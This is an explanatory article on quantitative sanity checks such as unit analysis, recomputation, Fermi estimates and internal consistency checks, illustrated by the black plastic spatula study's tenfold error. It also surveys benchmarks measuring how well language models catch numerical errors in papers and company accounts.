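# Quantitative sanity checks by language models, for oversight and forecasting

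## What a quantitative sanity check is

A quantitative sanity check is a quick test of whether a number could be right. It is less thorough than full verification, which requires returning to the data and redoing the work. Someone running a sanity check looks at the units, repeats the arithmetic, makes a rough estimate by a different method, or compares the number with a known figure. Scientists, engineers and accountants have long done this by hand. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do it too, and they also produce many of the numbers that need checking.

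A study of black plastic household goods shows what such a check can catch. Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2024), in *From e-waste to living space*, investigated whether old electronics casings were ending up in kitchen utensils and toys. They screened 203 products sold in the United States for bromine, a sign of flame retardants, and analysed the suspicious ones in detail. They estimated that a person using the utensils would take in 34,700 nanograms (billionths of a gram) a day of BDE-209, a flame retardant that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has banned. They compared this with the EPA's reference dose, a daily intake unlikely to carry any health risk, which is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. They wrote that this came to 42,000 nanograms a day for a 60-kilogram adult, which put the estimated exposure at 83% of the limit. Newspapers told people to throw out their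 spatulas.

But 7,000 times 60 is 420,000. The exposure was 8% of the limit.

Joe Schwarcz, a chemist at McGill University, noticed the error, which the journal's peer reviewers had missed, after readers kept asking whether to discard their utensils. In McGill Office for Science and Society's *Are Black Plastic Spatulas and Serving Spoons Safe to Use?*, he explained that the word "harmful" means little without a dose, so he compared the dose with the limit and redid the multiplication. Officials at New Zealand Food Safety also found the error and wrote to the journal, according to RNZ's *Error in viral black plastic spatula study results in ten-fold overestimation* (2024).

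In December 2024 the journal published a *Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'* (2024) by Liu, Brandsma and Schreder. It changed the description of the intake from one that "would approach" the reference dose to one that "remains an order of magnitude lower", and stated that the error did not affect the overall conclusion. Megan Liu, the lead author, called the error a typo and told Canada's National Post that "our recommendations remain the same". *How a simple math error sparked a panic* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, discusses that reply and considers the opposite mistake, in which an exposure first reported as 8% of the limit turned out to be 80%. Nobody would then have said that the recommendations stayed the same. The advice to throw out a spatula might survive a tenfold correction, but the urgency of a policy recommendation depends on the size of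 the exposure.

### Four checks on one paper

Checking units means checking whether the quantities in a calculation are of the right kind and on the right scale. A dimension is a kind of quantity, such as length or mass, and a unit is a scale for measuring it, such as the metre or the gram. The check requires only the units. Here, multiplying nanograms per kilogram per day by kilograms gives nanograms per day, the same unit as the exposure estimate, so the paper passes. If the paper had left out body weight and compared 34,700 nanograms per day directly with 7,000 nanograms per kilogram per day, the exposure would have looked like five times the limit, but the mismatched units would have revealed the mistake. Checking units can't catch a missing zero, because the units stay the same.

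The choice of units can make a missing zero easier or harder to see. Lumley (2025), in *Black spatulas*, points out that the EPA document gives the reference dose as 0.007 milligrams and the paper gives it as 7,000 nanograms, when both are 7 micrograms. In micrograms the faulty line would have read "7 times 60 is 42", and at least one of the three authors or the reviewers would very likely have noticed the error.

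The paper fails recomputation, a check that needs the inputs and the operation that connects them. Recomputation finds errors in arithmetic and copying, but it does not test the inputs, and one of them, the exposure estimate, was also wrong. When the first correction came out, Scientific American's *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic Spatulas Concern Scientists* reported that this estimate was still correct. Seven months later, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder's second *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’* (2025) replaced 34,700 nanograms a day with 7,900, about 2% of the limit, because they had misread a formula borrowed from earlier research.

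Mark Jones, an industrial chemist, had checked that number by recomputing it from the original paper's supplementary tables. Jones's *A Failed Quest* reports that the average concentration of BDE-209 in those tables, across all 20 products analysed in detail, including toys and hair accessories, is 1,095 milligrams per kilogram. With that average, the formula printed in the second correction gives about 34,600 nanograms a day, almost exactly the figure that the original paper had described as a median for kitchen utensils. The authors maintain that they did report the utensil median. The arithmetic supports Jones, although a misread formula could have produced nearly the same number by accident.

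The arithmetic behind the new figure is correct: 0.27 × 250,000 × 0.117 = 7,897.5. Jones still objects to it because the authors left out three utensils with too little BDE-209 to measure and two peelers that never touch hot oil. Counting those five as zero lowers the average to 3,480 and the median to zero. The authors reply that they meant a worst case, in which someone cooks with a utensil known to be contaminated. The remaining dispute is about what the figure should estimate, which a quick check can't settle.

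An independent rough estimate calculates the quantity without using the paper's formula. It is usually a Fermi estimate, which combines a few guessable quantities and is accurate to about a factor of ten. It takes some general knowledge and guessing, but it can reveal a wrong formula or input that recomputation would reproduce. For example, a spatula with 250 micrograms of BDE-209 per gram of plastic, the median level in the second correction, contains 25 milligrams if we guess that it weighs 100 grams. If we also guess that it lasts five years, and all the BDE-209 leached into food eaten by one person, that person would get about 13,700 nanograms a day. The original estimate of 34,700 nanograms a day is two and a half times the most the spatula could supply.

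That is a good reason to recheck a number that had gone unchanged through peer review and one published correction. It doesn't prove an error, because a spatula that lasted only two years could just about supply the dose, and some utensils contained far more than the median. But even the revised 7,900 requires more than half of the flame retardant to leave the plastic and reach one person's plate, which seems like a lot.

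Comparing a result with a known figure requires a trustworthy benchmark and a check that both measure the same thing. The 2024 estimate took its formula from *Brominated flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils* (Kuang, Abdallah and Harrad, 2018), which also provides a benchmark. That paper estimated median exposure from cooking with contaminated utensils at 60 nanograms a day for all the flame retardants it measured combined. The 2024 figure for BDE-209 alone was about 580 times higher. Some of that gap may be real, since the two teams bought different utensils in different countries, but such a large difference between studies using the same formula needs an explanation.

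A benchmark can mislead people who don't know what it stands for. Lumley explains that the EPA derived the reference dose from the highest dose tested in a mouse experiment, which did the mice no harm. The EPA divided that dose by 10 to allow for differences between species, by 10 again for differences between people, and by 3 for the difference between short and long exposure. The reference dose is therefore not a threshold of harm. Lumley's post at first said "multiplying" instead of "dividing". In another sanity check, a commenter questioned the direction of the adjustment by asking what sense it made to let people take 300 times the dose declared safe, and Lumley conceded the point.

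Percentages go wrong in a similar way when they are applied to the wrong group. This happened in two news reports about a tenfold error. Los Angeles Times' *Your black plastic kitchen utensils aren’t so toxic after all* (2024) reported toxic chemicals in 85% of 203 items, and RNZ reported much the same. The 85% in the paper's abstract refers to the products analysed in detail, which the researchers had chosen for their high bromine. According to Scientific American, 17 of the 203 items were contaminated, or 8%, so both news reports overstated the share about tenfold.

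### Measuring errors and checkers

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the mistaken limit of 42,000 is one order of magnitude below the correct 420,000. To compare many estimates, researchers often use the log error, which is the base-10 logarithm of the estimate divided by the true value. The mistaken limit has a log error of -1, while an estimate ten times too high would score 1 and a perfect one 0. If the authors' revised exposure is right, the original 34,700 was a little over four times too high, a log error of 0.64. The scale treats an overestimate and an underestimate by the same factor as equally bad, which is the symmetry requested of the study's authors on Gelman's blog.

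Other measures describe the checker, whether a person or a model. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of errors that the checker flags. If an experimenter plants 20 errors in a set of documents and a model flags 15 of them, its detection rate is 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of error-free items that the checker flags. If the model flags 8 of 80 error-free documents, its false-positive rate is 10%. Neither rate is very informative alone, because a useless checker that flagged every document would still have a detection rate of 100%.

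A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it is 90% sure of each of 50 verdicts, it should be right on about 45 of them. If it is right on only 30, its confidence is a poor guide to which verdicts need a second look, even if the verdicts are good on average.

### Why oversight needs quick checks

Oversight here means people checking the work of AI systems, with or without help from other AI systems. In many organisations it is somebody's job. Victoria University of Wellington's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (2026) describes the "human in the loop", who must review the AI's output, has the authority to overturn it, and works under a lot of pressure.

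AI produces more work than people can check. The economist Christian Catalini argues, in MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?*, that AI can now produce complex work at almost no cost, while biology fixes the time a person takes to check it. Catalini and two colleagues call people's limited capacity to check work "human verification bandwidth". Taipei Times (2026) uses the phrase to warn that firms hiring fewer junior analysts save money now but will later lack people who can spot a bad number. The computer scientist Martin Monperrus writes that an AI drafts fifty research papers in the few hours a careful reader needs to evaluate one, and concludes that people should not do the checking at all.

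These arguments use round numbers rather than measurements, and Monperrus's conclusion goes further than the premise. A reader who can't verify fifty papers line by line may still be able to test the most important number in each. Quick checks catch the errors that are easy to find, and some of those are very large. In the spatula case, one multiplication that took a few seconds corrected a tenfold error. Correcting a further factor of four took a chemist with the supplementary tables and a long correspondence with the journal.

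A natural next step is to have a language model do the quick checks. The utensil study inspired The Black Spatula Project, which tests how well models find errors in scientific papers, and Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reports that AI agents are finding decades-old faults.

### Which numbers to check first

A long analysis may contain hundreds of figures, most of which could be wrong without affecting the conclusion. The ones to check first are those that would change the conclusion if they were wrong. Osmani argues similarly in *Agentic Code Review* that the amount of review an AI-written code change needs depends almost entirely on its "blast radius", meaning how much would break if the change were faulty.

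In practice, a checker starts with the claim that somebody will act on, lists the numbers it rests on, and asks how far each would have to move before the claim failed. For the utensils, the claim was that exposure comes close to the limit. Body weight hardly matters, because with the correct multiplication an adult of 50 kilograms is at 10% of the limit and one of 80 kilograms is at 6%. The limit for a whole adult matters a great deal, because raising it tenfold turns an alarming result into an unremarkable one. Hackaday's *Human civilization and the black plastic kitchen utensils panic* (2024) likewise argues that a multiplication "at the core of the conclusion" deserved checking twice. The exposure estimate is the other half of the comparison and deserved just as much attention, but it wasn't corrected until the following July.

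Ranking numbers by their consequences, instead of checking whatever looks odd, has the advantage that it doesn't depend on anyone being surprised. FlowingData, a site about data and statistics, says that a figure of 80% of the safe limit should have raised suspicion immediately. Perhaps it should have, but 80% is not an absurd number, and the researchers had found the contamination they were looking for. *How a simple math error sparked a panic* suggests that this was part of the problem, because people check a result that spoils their story but may not recheck one that fits it perfectly.

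Whether the error matters depends on which conclusion is meant, and much of the dispute over the correction is about this. Toxic-Free Future (2025), the advocacy group where two of the three authors work, says that the exposure example was never among the study's core aims, and that the comparison with the reference dose appeared in neither the abstract nor the conclusions. The group is right if the claim is that flame retardants from old electronics are getting into kitchenware, because that claim doesn't depend on the multiplication. But the people who threw out their spatulas were acting on the claim that the kitchenware was dangerous, which was based on the product of 7,000 and 60.

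## Checking units and scale

Scientists call the formal version of a unit check dimensional analysis, and it takes only addition and subtraction.

Each quantity gets a list of exponents, one for each basic dimension. Length, mass and time are enough for mechanics. An area is a length times a length, so its list is (2, 0, 0). A speed is a length divided by a time, so its list is (1, 0, -1). Multiplying two quantities adds their lists, and dividing one by another subtracts the second list from the first. Squaring a quantity doubles its list, so the squared error of a sales forecast in dollars is in square dollars. Pure numbers such as 2 or 60 have a list of zeros. Adding two quantities, comparing them or setting them equal makes sense only if their lists match.

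Suppose a report gives a car's stopping distance as the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration.

| Quantity | Length | Mass | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 | 0 | -1 |
| Speed squared | 2 | 0 | -2 |
| Deceleration | 1 | 0 | -2 |
| Speed squared ÷ (2 × deceleration) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last line is a length, as a distance should be. If the report's formula had used the speed instead of its square, the result would have been (0, 0, 1), which is a time, and the formula would have been wrong whatever numbers went into it.

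Units matter once we substitute numbers into a formula. Suppose a car is travelling at 72 kilometres per hour and slows by 5 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. The speed converts to 20 metres per second, so the distance is 400 divided by 10, or 40 metres. Someone who forgets to convert and squares 72 gets 518.4.

A units library prevents that mistake by attaching a unit to every number. Pint, a Python library, also gives 518.4, but in a mixture of kilometres, hours, metres and seconds. It converts the result to 40 metres when the user asks for metres, and stops with an error if the user asks for seconds or tries to add a distance to a time.

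*Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the units library pint when solving science and mathematics problems. A language model proposes each step of a solution in a fixed format, with the operation, the inputs, the result and its unit. An ordinary program then redoes the calculation and discards the step if the result is off by more than one part in 100,000 or the dimensions don't match. A second model judges whether the surviving steps make sense. Adding the program improved results on science questions by 3.6% on average, but the program checks arithmetic as well as units, so the unit check accounts for only part of the gain. A document checker called SKEPTHICAL also uses a units library.

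The program also relies on a small language model to read the starting units from the question. The model captured all the given quantities correctly in 95.2% of cases, so in about one problem in twenty, the program would check calculations that began from a missing or wrong input.

This kind of check can catch errors that even specialists make. *SciCode-Verified* (2026), an audit of a set of scientific programming problems, found instructions that gave a quantity in inverse square ångströms (Å⁻²) instead of square ångströms (Å²). An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.

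### Errors that pass

Dimensional analysis ignores the size of the numbers, so it misses any error that leaves the dimensions alone. Some of these errors are enormous.

| Mistake | Example | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prefix or scale word | Writing $3 billion for $3 million | 1,000 times |
| Lost unit | Copying "5" from a column in cubic metres and calling it litres | 1,000 times |
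| Total for per-person figure | Giving a town of 88,000 people's water use as one resident's | 88,000 times |
| Power for energy | Writing that a 1-megawatt machine uses 1 megawatt-hour in a year | 8,760 times |
| Percent for percentage point | Writing that a rate rose by 1% when it went from 4% to 5%, a rise of 25% | 25 times |
| Missing pure number | Leaving the 2 out of the stopping-distance formula | 2 times |

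Power and energy have different dimensions, because energy is power multiplied by time. A dimensional check catches a writer's confusion of the two if the figure is still in megawatts, but not if the writer has also changed the label to megawatt-hours. The check can also catch confusion between total and per-person figures if "person" is defined as a dimension. It isn't a physical one, but the Python library pint lets users add their own, and litres then no longer match litres per person.

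Models also make scale errors of this kind. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) describes a small model that had to report a company's accounts in units of 10,000 yuan. The working capital should have been -19,368.16, but the model gave -1,936.82, as if it had divided by 100,000 instead of 10,000.

A unit check can miss a wrong numerical factor, because pure numbers have no units. *CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 520 mostly graduate-level problems in condensed matter physics, the physics of solids and liquids. One problem asks for the lifetime of a particle that decays into two identical lighter ones. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 both gave a lifetime four times too long, with 32π where the correct formula has 8π. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct answer and finished by checking its units, but the two wrong answers also had the correct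 units.

A model can just as easily pick the wrong quantity with the right unit. A car's initial speed and final speed are both speeds, and Zi and colleagues used such swaps to generate training examples of bad steps that their program would accept. In finance, the mistake is usually in the date. Kim and Huang (2026), in *FinRetrieval*, asked AI agents for 500 specific figures from company accounts. The best agent got 46 wrong, and in 29 of those it had looked up the wrong period, which a unit check would miss because revenue is in dollars whichever year it comes from. Kim and Huang, who work for the company that supplied the database, attribute much of the problem to the database's undocumented way of naming financial years.

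### A thousandfold error in print

In the book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google wanted to build in Cerrillos, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the roughly 88,000 people who lived there.

Google's filing gave 169 litres a second, or 5,329,584,000 litres a year. Hao divided this by the residents' annual consumption, which a government document gave as 5,097,946 litres, and got 1,045. The units cancelled, as they should in a ratio, but the document had mistakenly labelled cubic metres as litres. Hao (2025) published a correction that December. The residents had used 5,097,946,720 litres, so the ratio was 1.045.

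Dividing by the number of people helped catch the error, whereas a units library would have accepted the document's label. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, Masley calculated that the original figure left each resident with about 0.2 litres a day. An adult needs 2 to 4 litres a day just to drink, and the average Chilean buys about 180 from the municipal supply. The corrected figure comes to about 159 litres a day, which is believable. Per-person figures are easier to check because most people can tell that a glass of water a day is too little, even if they don't know how many litres a town should use in a year.

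The same book contained another error. Hao wrote that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. As Masley points out, the underlying study gave that figure for water withdrawn from rivers and other sources, most of which goes back. Its figure for water that evaporates was about eleven times smaller. No unit check could find this error, because both figures are volumes of water per year. Hao corrected it as well, changing "consume" to "use".

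Masley and Hao still disagree about the 169 litres a second, the most Google would have been allowed to draw. Masley notes that a Google data centre in Oregon with the same limit used about a fifth of it. Hao kept the full figure, with the wording "could use", because scientists haven't agreed on how much to reduce it. With either figure, the data centre's estimated water use is no longer a thousand times the town's.

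### How often models get units wrong

Researchers have tested models on units for several years. Work on "dimension perception" appeared in 2023. NUMCoT, a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues, examined how the choice of numerals and units affects step-by-step reasoning. Those results come from models that are now long out of date.

More recent studies find that unit errors make up a small share of models' errors. In *CMPhysBench*, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the wrong answers of 17 models by cause. It attributed zero to six of each model's errors to units or dimensions, always under 2% of that model's total. Misused concepts and faulty mathematics accounted for most of the rest. These classifications may be unreliable, since GPT-4o did poorly on the problems itself. The share of unit errors was also lower because the models made many other errors, with even the best model getting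 only about 29% of the answers right.

Still, other studies report similar figures. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), which classifies failures across many models and sets of problems, puts the prevalence of unit conversion errors at 1.82%. In *FinChain* (2025), six models made unit or precision errors on 1.5% to 6% of 200 finance questions. Checking only the units of a model's work would miss nearly all of its errors.

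But a low average can hide a model that fails badly on one kind of problem. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) took 1,000 simple word problems and restated the quantities in a smaller unit, such as centimetres instead of metres, but still asked for the answer in the larger one. Four of the five systems tested scored between 97.1% and 99.9%. Mistral Small 4 fell from 98.0% on the original wording to 69.9%. In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long, and the question asks for the total in metres. The model correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres, then answered 3,630 metres. It got 44% of problems of that type right, compared with 98% of those that required adding two volumes.

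Of its 301 wrong answers, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. This suggests that when two figures that should agree differ by almost exactly a power of ten, the first thing to look for is a wrong unit or a missing zero. Comparing dimensions alone would not catch the carpenter error, since 3,630 metres is a valid length. Repeating the calculation in pint would catch it, because 11 times 330 centimetres converts to 36.3 metres.

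Automatic checkers can also misread numbers because of their format. Atta-Duncan's grading program at first rejected answers such as 1.494 × 10⁴ because it recognised scientific notation only in the form 1.494e4. On the problems that used scientific notation, it accepted 1.7% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B before a fix to how it read numbers, and 98.8% afterwards.

Part of the trouble may be that models don't always convert units before comparing quantities. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked open models of modest size questions such as whether 110 centimetres is larger than 1.2 metres. The models did well when the quantities were far apart and much worse when they were close. For pairs of lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, two crude cues, which number was bigger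 and which unit was bigger, explained 76% of the variation in one model's preferences. The true difference between the lengths explained 2%. This matters less for sanity checks, because the errors worth catching are usually much larger than a factor of 1.6. For closer comparisons, it is safer to convert both figures to the same unit first.

### When the unit changes partway through

An analysis often passes from one model or person to another, and a unit can change on the way. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, simulated this with school mathematics problems. They gave 13 models the first few steps of a solution to finish, once with the correct steps and once with altered ones. One type of alteration inserted an arithmetic error, such as 9 × 4 = 15. Another switched the unit, so that 8 days of jogging for 30 minutes a day came to 14,400 seconds instead of 240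 minutes. They used 100 problems for each type.

The average model lost 18 percentage points of accuracy after an arithmetic error and about 9 after a change of unit. The table shows the losses for the eight models whose parameter count (the number of adjustable values inside the model) is public.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Loss after arithmetic error (points) | Loss after change of unit (points) |
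|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 3 | 58 | 33 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 | 56 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 35 | 7 |
| Ministral 8B | 8 | 29 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 | 3 | 7 |
| Mistral Large | 675 | 8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 685 | 6 | 6 |

Small models lose far more points after an arithmetic error than after a change of unit. Large models lose much less after an arithmetic error, about as much as they lose after a change of unit. OpenAI's GPT 5.2, whose size is not public, lost 7 points after an arithmetic error and 8 after a change of unit. With only 100 problems, a difference of a few points could easily be chance. The researchers mark only two of the unit losses as statistically significant, those of Ministral 3B and GPT-4o-mini, which lost 20 points.

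Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also report that arithmetic errors often prompt a model to recheck the work, while unit errors "frequently cascade silently". In one of their examples, Gemini 3 Flash called a wrong sum a typo and corrected it. In another, GPT-4o-mini was asked how many minutes it takes to wash 64 windows, and the altered step gave the time as 9,600 seconds. The model worked out the correct answer, 160 minutes, but then converted it back to seconds and answered 9,600.

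If this is a general pattern, it is a problem for anyone who relies on a model to notice unit errors in its own work. But the claim rests on examples. The researchers didn't count how often each kind of error led to rechecking, and GPT-4o-mini also carried an arithmetic error through to its answer without flagging it.

The altered units also weren't really errors. Eight half-hours are 14,400 seconds, so a model that accepted the step accepted a true statement. The test measures whether a model keeps track of the unit it should answer in, but many of the questions, as the researchers acknowledge, don't specify one. A correct answer in seconds could therefore count as wrong. In one of their examples of success, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the right answer after wrongly describing 10,800 seconds as an incorrect figure for 3 hours.

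False alarms are also a problem with the otherwise appealing method of asking a model the same question in different units and flagging any disagreement. Atta-Duncan tried a version of this on 120 problems, writing the quantities in three equivalent ways, including as fractions, as percentages and in smaller units. Across all the systems and settings, this produced 1,200 sets of three answers. The answers disagreed in 122 sets, and only one of those disagreements pointed to a real error, so a user would have investigated 121 false alarms to catch one mistake. The systems got nearly every problem right, which left few errors to find, and the method might do better on harder problems.

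## Checking the numbers in a document against each other

Readers can find many errors without looking outside the document, because authors often print the same number in several places or include numbers that can be calculated from others. For example, a table may include a total of its rows, a summary may repeat a result from page 40, or a report may say sales grew 25% and also give the sales for both years. If two such numbers are inconsistent, at least one is wrong, and a reader can notice this without knowing the subject. The utensil study printed the wrong product beside the two numbers it had multiplied.

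Checking a document's numbers against each other doesn't reveal which number is wrong when they conflict. It also misses any error that an author carries consistently through the whole document, because the numbers still agree.

### The procedure

Checking a document's numbers against each other takes four steps. The checker finds the numbers and records exactly where each one appears, lists the relations that must hold between them, recomputes each relation, and drops the failures that rounding or missing items could explain. A language model is useful for the first two steps, because numbers in prose come in too many forms for an ordinary program to find them all. Ordinary code is better for recomputing the relations. Deciding which failures to drop takes judgment, and a checker that skips this step will raise a lot of false alarms.

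*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes SKEPTHICAL, a system that reviews scientific papers and follows much of this procedure. Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, separately read the paper and list the numerical statements worth checking. For each statement, they have to copy the number exactly as printed and at least eight consecutive words around it. A program keeps only the statements on which the two lists agree. A third model, GPT-4.1, then sees the copied passage without the number the others reported and has to identify the number printed there. If its answer differs, the system drops the statement. Without precautions like these, a model that misreads a 3 as an 8 will report an error that isn't in the paper.

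SKEPTHICAL sorts the statements into eleven kinds of check, including row totals, column totals, percentages that should add up to 100, ratios, differences and constants that recur across the paper. Each kind has its own short Python function, so no language model does the arithmetic. The table shows some errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in real papers and the relation each one breaks.

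| Relation | What the altered paper contained | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shares add up to 100% | 40% of cases ruled out, "the remaining 75%" acceptable | 40 + 75 = 115 |
| A ratio matches its parts | A 200-fold speed-up, from 13 hours to 6 minutes | 780 minutes ÷ 6 = 130 |
| A constant stays the same | 370 in one section, 360 in two other places | 370 ≠ 360 |
| The abstract matches the body | 140 galaxies in the abstract, 14 in the body | Ten times too many |

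Fixed functions can't cover everything, so GPT-5.5 reads the whole paper again, looking for errors that both models missed the first time and for quantities that change between distant sections. The system discards any finding whose supporting quotation doesn't appear in the paper, and labels the rest as not mechanically verified.

### Rounding and missing items

The speed-up in the table shows how to allow for rounding. The original paper reported that a calculation had become about 200 times faster, going from about 13 hours to 4 minutes. Thirteen hours is 780 minutes, and 780 ÷ 4 is 195. Rounding can explain the difference from 200, because "about 13 hours" could mean anything from 12.5 to 13.5 hours, and "4 minutes" anything from 3.5 to 4.5. The ratio could therefore be as low as 750 ÷ 4.5, or 167, and as high as 810 ÷ 3.5, or 231. In the altered version, with 6 minutes, the ratio must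 be between 115 and 147, so rounding can't explain the 200.

Rounding to a whole percentage changes a share by up to half a percentage point, so five rounded shares can add up to anything from 98 to 102 without an error. A checker that requires a total of exactly 100 will flag many correct tables.

If a table lists only some of the parts of a total, the listed parts should add up to less than the total, so a shortfall isn't evidence of an error. An excess suggests an error, unless one of the missing parts could be negative, such as a loss or a repayment. The checker therefore has to decide whether the list is complete before recomputing the sum.

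### Planted errors in research papers

Zubeldia and colleagues tested SKEPTHICAL and eleven other reviewing systems on 30 papers from 2026, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The papers were at most 20 pages long and appeared after the models' training data ended. The researchers used language models to plant 357 errors of four types: numbers, mathematics, citations and general faults such as typos and contradictions. Each type came in three severities. For numbers, a subtle error might change the second decimal place, a clear one might swap two digits, and a blatant one might be wrong by a factor of ten. Each paper had three altered copies, each with one error of every type, and one unaltered copy for measuring false alarms.

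Three AI judges from different companies decided by majority vote whether each review had found each error. One of the researchers did the same for a single paper without seeing the judges' verdicts, and agreed with them on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the judges had credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so the detection rates may be slightly too high.

The systems included three general-purpose models that were current in spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their developers have each since released a stronger model. The researchers ran each model with two prompts. One was a single sentence asking for a referee's report, and the other was nearly 6,000 words long and contained SKEPTHICAL's full instructions. They also ran both prompts in Claude Code, a coding agent that can run programs, with Claude Opus 4.7 as its model. Each field had about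 45 planted numerical errors, and the table shows the share that each system found.

| System | Prompt | Astrophysics (%) | Machine learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Full instructions | 91 | 87 |
| SKEPTHICAL | Its own | 80 | 91 |
| GPT-5.5 | Full instructions | 80 | 91 |
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 80 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Full instructions | 79 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 56 | 56 |
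| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full instructions | 58 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Code | One sentence | 42 | 42 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | Its own | 53 | Not tested |
| PaperAudit-Bench detector | Its own | 7 | 4 |
| OpenReviewer-8B | Its own | 0 | 2 |

The margins of error are between about 7 and 19 points either way for all but the weakest systems, so small differences mean little. The last two systems are small open models that their developers had trained to review machine learning papers, and they found almost nothing, even in that field.

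Across all four types of error, SKEPTHICAL found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning, while GPT-5.5 with the full instructions found 61% and 81%. SKEPTHICAL's lead in astrophysics came mostly from citations, because it downloads and reads the cited papers, but it had no such advantage with numbers.

Averaged over the ten stronger systems, detection of numerical errors in astrophysics rose with severity, from 54% for subtle errors to 59% for clear ones and 72% for blatant ones. With only the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 42% of the subtle errors in astrophysics and 47% in machine learning, but every blatant one in both fields. The blatant errors matter most for a sanity check, which is meant to catch large mistakes.

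Some of the subtle errors may have been impossible to find. In one paper, a table row was altered from 47,279 galaxies to 47,269, but the abstract rounded the total to about 290,000, so checking the table against it couldn't reveal a difference of ten.

### What the prompt and the code each add

Claude Code detected 42% of numerical errors in astrophysics papers with a one-sentence prompt and 91% with the full instructions, using the same model and tools. According to the logs, the agent given the one-sentence prompt only read the paper and replied, although it could run code. With the full instructions, it wrote and ran 21 multi-line Python scripts. This raised the cost about fivefold, to $1.73 a paper, and the time from a minute and a half to nearly nine minutes.

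Most of the gain probably came from telling the model to check the numbers rather than from the scripts. There were only 21 scripts across 60 reviews, and Claude Opus 4.7 also improved from 56% to 79% with the same change of prompt and no tools.

Results from a third prompt support this. The prompt was 471 words long and mostly just named the four kinds of error, with a brief example of each. With it, Claude Code found 89% of the numerical errors in astrophysics and 91% in machine learning, and GPT-5.5 found 89% and 96%. The other 5,500 words of instructions in the full prompt barely improved these two systems' detection of wrong numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, found 29% of the numerical errors in astrophysics with the short prompt and 58% with the full one.

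The long instructions did reduce false alarms in astrophysics, but not in machine learning. With the short prompt, 17% to 27% of the flags that the three models raised on unaltered astrophysics papers were false, compared with 3% to 6% with the long instructions.

The fairest way to measure what running code adds is to compare Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code under the same instructions, because both use the same underlying model. With the full instructions, Claude Code did better by 12 points (about five errors) in astrophysics and by 2 points in machine learning. Only the astrophysics gain was statistically significant. With the short prompt, it gained 2 points in astrophysics and 12 in machine learning. With the one-sentence prompt, it did about 13 points worse than the plain model in both fields. So running code helps somewhat if the prompt includes instructions to check things, but these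 figures don't show where it helps most.

Code also lets a person rerun the check and see exactly which numbers went into it, a benefit that detection rates don't measure. Zubeldia and colleagues point out that when a model finds an error in a single reading, nobody can inspect how it did so.

SKEPTHICAL's numerical audit identified 27 of the 45 numerical errors in the astrophysics papers, and other parts of the system found 9 more. The audit missed the rest because it never selected those statements for checking. Part of the reason may be that it requires two models to pick the same statement, which keeps out invented numbers but also drops real ones that only one model noticed.

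Running two different checkers would reduce the number of missed errors. SKEPTHICAL and the fully instructed Claude Code caught the same numerical errors in astrophysics no more often than chance would predict. SKEPTHICAL missed 20% of the errors and Claude Code missed 9%, so if their misses are independent, both would miss only about 2%. But running both would also produce the false alarms of each.

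### Correct sums over incomplete accounts

Company accounts seem ideal for this check, because accounting rules fix many of the relations between figures. Assets must equal liabilities plus shareholders' equity, and the cash at the end of the cash flow statement must match the cash on the balance sheet. In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) took the accounts of 43 large American companies and made altered versions by changing a single figure, usually by 0.5% to 20%. The main test had 43 clean sets of accounts and 62 altered ones. Panda gave each model a checklist of relations to test and asked whether the accounts contained an error. Most of the models were run in March 2026, and the three GPT-5 models in May.

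| Model | Altered accounts flagged (%) | Clean accounts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50 | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 | 51 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 94 | 74 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87 | 84 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6; MiniMax M2.5; DeepSeek V3.2; GPT-5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 | 100 | 100 |

Nine of the fourteen models flagged at least 95% of the clean accounts. The seven in the last row flagged every set of accounts, so their perfect detection rate is no evidence that they can tell flawed accounts from clean ones.

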